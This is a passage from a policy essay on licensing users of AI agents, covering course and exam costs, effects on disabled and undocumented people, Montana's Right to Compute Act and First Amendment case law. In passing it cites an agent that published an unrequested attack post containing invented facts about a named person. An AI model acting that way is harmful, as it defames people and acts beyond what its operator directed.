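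The effect of the license matters most, but nobody has measured it. The results of the DeKalb trial of driver education were consistent with at most a 2 percent reduction in crash risk. If a course for agent users reduced risk by no more than that, it would be worth requiring only for people whose agents could do thousands of dollars of harm.

A practical exam without a compulsory course could be cheaper. An hour of the applicant's time at $20 and an hour of an examiner's at $50 come to $70, plus any time the applicant spends practicing. If the exam cut harm by 20 percent, it would break even at $350 of harm per applicant. But testing 10 million people one at a time would take about 5,600 examiners a full year, and the government would have to find and pay them.

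### People who can't get a license

Some people would give up their agents to avoid the course. Their loss would not be much greater than the burden of taking it, or they would have taken it. People who can't get a license at all may lose far more.

A blind man might use an agent to fill in web forms that his screen reader can't handle. A woman with a brain injury might rely on one to keep her appointments and pay her bills on time. If the agent replaces one hour a week of paid help at $20, losing it costs her about $1,040 a year, more than four times the cost of the longest course. These users could also fail an exam for reasons unrelated to the risk they pose. If candidates have to spot an agent's mistakes by watching a screen, the blind man would fail even if he could find them by listening to the agent's log.

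Someone refused a license could still use an agent that asks for approval before it sends anything, but this would help some disabled people very little. A person who needs several minutes to read and answer each request may use an agent to avoid that work. The government could instead let a licensed relative or care worker supervise the agent, as an experienced driver supervises a learner. The supervisor would then see much of the user's private correspondence, which the user may not want.

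Identity checks shut out other people. OpenAI already requires a government ID from individuals who want to use its models for cyber defense. Requiring one from every agent user would exclude people without a passport or driver's license, including some refugees and homeless people who have lost their papers. A woman hiding from a violent former husband may have papers but be afraid to appear on a register. Officials could keep the register private and accept other evidence, such as a letter from a shelter, but weaker proof would make it easier for one person to register under several names.

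The estimate also uses $20 an hour for everyone's time, which hides differences between applicants. A single parent with two jobs may not have twelve free hours. When Louisiana required 15-year-olds to take a long driving course, about a third fewer of them got licenses.

### Who gains when others are kept out

Economists often object that licensing protects people who are already licensed from competition. Much of the evidence on occupations comes from the labor economist Morris Kleiner. In a survey he published with Alan Krueger in 2013, 29 percent of American workers had a government license for their job, and licensing was associated with about 18 percent higher pay. Some of that gap may reflect differences in ability that the survey did not measure. But government certification, which usually leaves uncertified people free to do the work, was associated with a much smaller gain. This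 suggests that licensed workers earn more partly because licensing keeps competitors out.

Kleiner also studied whether stricter licensing gets customers better care. He and Robert Kudrle compared the teeth of Air Force recruits who had grown up in states with stricter and looser rules for licensing dentists. The stricter rules raised prices, but the recruits' teeth were no better. The study compared degrees of licensing, so it doesn't show what would happen if anyone could practice dentistry.

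The usual reply, that people licensed for personal use have no competitors to exclude, is right about most users. A dentist can charge more when there are fewer dentists, but someone whose agent books her vacation gains nothing when her neighbor can't have one. The reply is weaker for people who run small businesses through their agents, because a licensed seller may well gain if a rival fails the exam.

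Large companies could gain too, because complying would cost them less per customer than it would cost smaller competitors. If a system that checks licenses costs $5 million, that is 50 cents per customer for a company with 10 million customers and $100 per customer for a startup with 50,000. Course providers would profit from longer courses. Professionals might welcome a strict exam, since a person who can't use an agent to dispute a tax bill may have to pay an accountant. Although the users themselves have no competitors to keep out, lawmakers should be wary when any of these groups asks for more requirements.

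### Right-to-compute laws

In some American states, requiring a license might be unlawful even if it did more good than harm. Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute, which favors lighter regulation, explain in *Right to compute explained* that "right to compute" laws aim to let people develop and use AI without a government "permission slip".

Montana passed the first right-to-compute law in April 2025. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) limits government actions that restrict people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes, and so infringe their rights to property and free expression. Such restrictions must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Courts apply nearly the same standard, known as strict scrutiny, to laws that regulate what people may say. The Act counts a "test" or a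 "permit" as a government action, so it clearly covers a license for agent users.

An interest counts as compelling only if the government can't achieve it by less restrictive means. The Act's examples include stopping conduct that deceives or defrauds the public, and protecting people from anyone who knowingly spreads deepfakes. Other interests can also qualify, and the preamble mentions industry leaders' concerns about high risks to public health and safety. Montana could therefore argue for a license that covers only agents able to damage other people's systems. Requiring every user to take a course would be much harder to defend, because registration or built-in limits on agents would be less restrictive. The state would also need evidence that the license was necessary, and no trial has yet shown that training or testing users reduces harm.

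The Act binds state and local government but does not override federal law. It is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature could pass a license law as an exception to it. A challenger might then argue that the right comes from the Montana constitution, as the Act's findings state.

Other states have considered similar bills. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would stop local governments and state agencies from imposing any "permit requirement" on lawful computing unless it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The bill's definition of a state agency excludes the legislature, which suggests that legislators could still create a license. A House committee approved an amended version on June 10, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*, but the full House had not passed it by August. New Hampshire's bill did not become law in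 2026, and legislators sent it for further study, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)*. A separate New Hampshire proposal would have put the right to compute into the state constitution without stating any exceptions.

Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026) lists South Carolina and Virginia as well. It reports that the bills appear to follow a model from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group. Leslie Zellers of the Local Solutions Support Center, which opposes the bills, compares AI to smoking. She says a state may ban smoking indoors because one person's right ends where another's begins, and the right to compute likewise ends when a government has a legitimate reason to regulate, such as protecting older people from scams.

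That argument resembles Mill's, and supporters of the bills could accept much of it, but they disagree about how strong the government's reason must be. In *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations*, Lee and Castro (2025) want to prevent governments from imposing rules without valid evidence of harm and foreseeable risks. Driver's licenses might have failed that standard at first, since states introduced them before anyone had good data on crashes. For agents, the standard would favor waiting for a trial before requiring an exam.

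### Permission to publish

Congress could require a federal license despite Montana's Act, but the First Amendment's protection of free speech restricts Congress as well as the states. American courts are especially suspicious of laws that make people get permission before they speak.

In *Lovell v. City of Griffin* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Jehovah's Witness who had sold religious pamphlets door to door in Griffin, Georgia. The city banned people from distributing literature of any kind without written permission from the city manager, and the Court held that this subjected the press to "license and censorship".

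A later case involved a much milder rule. The village of Stratton, Ohio, required people who went door to door for a cause to get a free permit. They also had to carry the permit and identify themselves if a resident or the police asked, according to FIRE's *Watchtower Bible and Tract Society of New York v. Village of Stratton*. An appeals court upheld most of the rule as a way to prevent fraud and protect privacy. It thought canvassers had already given up their anonymity by showing their faces.

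The Supreme Court disagreed in 2002, by eight votes to one. In a passage that the privacy group EPIC quotes, the Court called it offensive to make people notify officials and get a permit before talking with their neighbors about public matters. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Watchtower Bible and Tract Society v. Village of Stratton*, the ruling protected anonymous political speech as well as religious and political canvassing.

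An AI license would demand more than Stratton's permit, which required no course or exam. If a user needs a license to have her agent write to every household on her street about a school closure, she needs the government's permission to speak to her neighbors. Identity checks raise the same problem. Coleman (2026) told Kentucky legislators that requiring ID to use AI burdens people's rights to receive information and to speak anonymously.

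The conditions of a license could also raise constitutional problems. A post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog at Reason, argues that the government could not make users of an AI platform swear not to create certain harmful or misleading material, because much of that material is constitutionally protected. A course in the "ethical use" of AI would be legally safer if it taught users about fraud and defamation law than if it made them promise to avoid lawful but unpleasant speech.

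### Whose speech an agent's message is

These precedents matter less if what an agent writes isn't anybody's speech. Legal scholars disagree about whose speech it is, as Salib (2024) describes. Cass Sunstein thinks an AI system's output is best understood as its user's speech, while Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo attribute it to the programmers. Salib thinks it usually belongs to neither, because these systems can express countless opinions that no user or programmer has held. A person who asks an AI a question is no more the author of the answer than if she had asked a human.

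*Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that models have no intentions. It adds that if the output isn't speech, users have no free-speech right to receive it. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) warns that governments could then dictate what AI systems can and must say. It criticizes a judge who complained that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

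For agents, the answer probably depends on how much of the message comes from the user. The letter about the school closure expresses the user's opinion even if the agent chose every word, much as a politician's speech is still his when an aide writes it. But MJ Rathbun's operator said he neither ordered nor read the attack on Scott Shambaugh, and if that is true, he can hardly claim that the post expressed his views. A user's claim that the result is her own speech weakens as she leaves more to the agent, so a license for high-autonomy agents would have a better chance in court than one for everyone who writes with AI.

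Even on Salib's view, the First Amendment would place some limits on regulation. He notes that it also applies, less strictly, to rules that burden speech indirectly by regulating an activity or tool people use to speak, such as a loudspeaker. A license for agents that write and publish looks much like such a rule.

### Licensing conduct and leaving speech alone

A government could try to avoid conflict with free speech by licensing only what agents do, not what they say. Few people think a driver's license violates free speech just because people drive to protests, since the state requires it for every trip, for reasons unrelated to what anyone says on arrival. A license required only for driving to protests would raise a free speech objection.

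In March 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Chiles v. Salazar* that a state can't avoid stricter review by calling speech conduct. The case concerned a Colorado law that banned licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who only talks with her clients, argued that the law restricted her speech. Colorado replied that it was regulating treatment. The Court sided with Chiles by eight votes to one because the state was regulating only speech in her case, and it sent the case back for stricter review. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, expects the decision to stop states from relabeling online speech as conduct.

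The decision also leaves room for a license. A law may burden speech incidentally if the speech is closely tied to separate unlawful conduct, or if the law restricts expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to the conduct's message. The Court also noted that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with professionals' qualifications and have not dictated their point of view. An exam on how to limit an agent's access would fit that tradition because it tests a qualification.

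A license would be legally safest if it covered agents that move other people's money or change other people's computer systems. A limit on how many strangers an agent may contact is riskier, even if it applies to every message regardless of content, because Stratton's permit also applied to every canvasser's message and was struck down. The government would do better to limit automated bulk mailing than to require permission for a single letter. It should also avoid giving officials broad discretion to refuse applicants, which was a weakness of the rules in *Lovell* and, for guns, *Bruen*.

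The rule on publishing is the most vulnerable part of the three-stage scheme. Unlicensed users could publish anything their agents had drafted, but they would have to post it themselves. The state could argue that this leaves them free to express any opinion and requires only a click. A court might answer that Stratton's canvassers could have written letters instead, and the village still had no right to require a permit to canvass door to door.

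Lawmakers could reduce the risk by not requiring a license for publishing. MJ Rathbun's operator would still have needed a license before his agent offered code to strangers, but not before it published the post about Shambaugh. Defamation law would still apply to the facts the agent invented, since the First Amendment gives defamation little protection.
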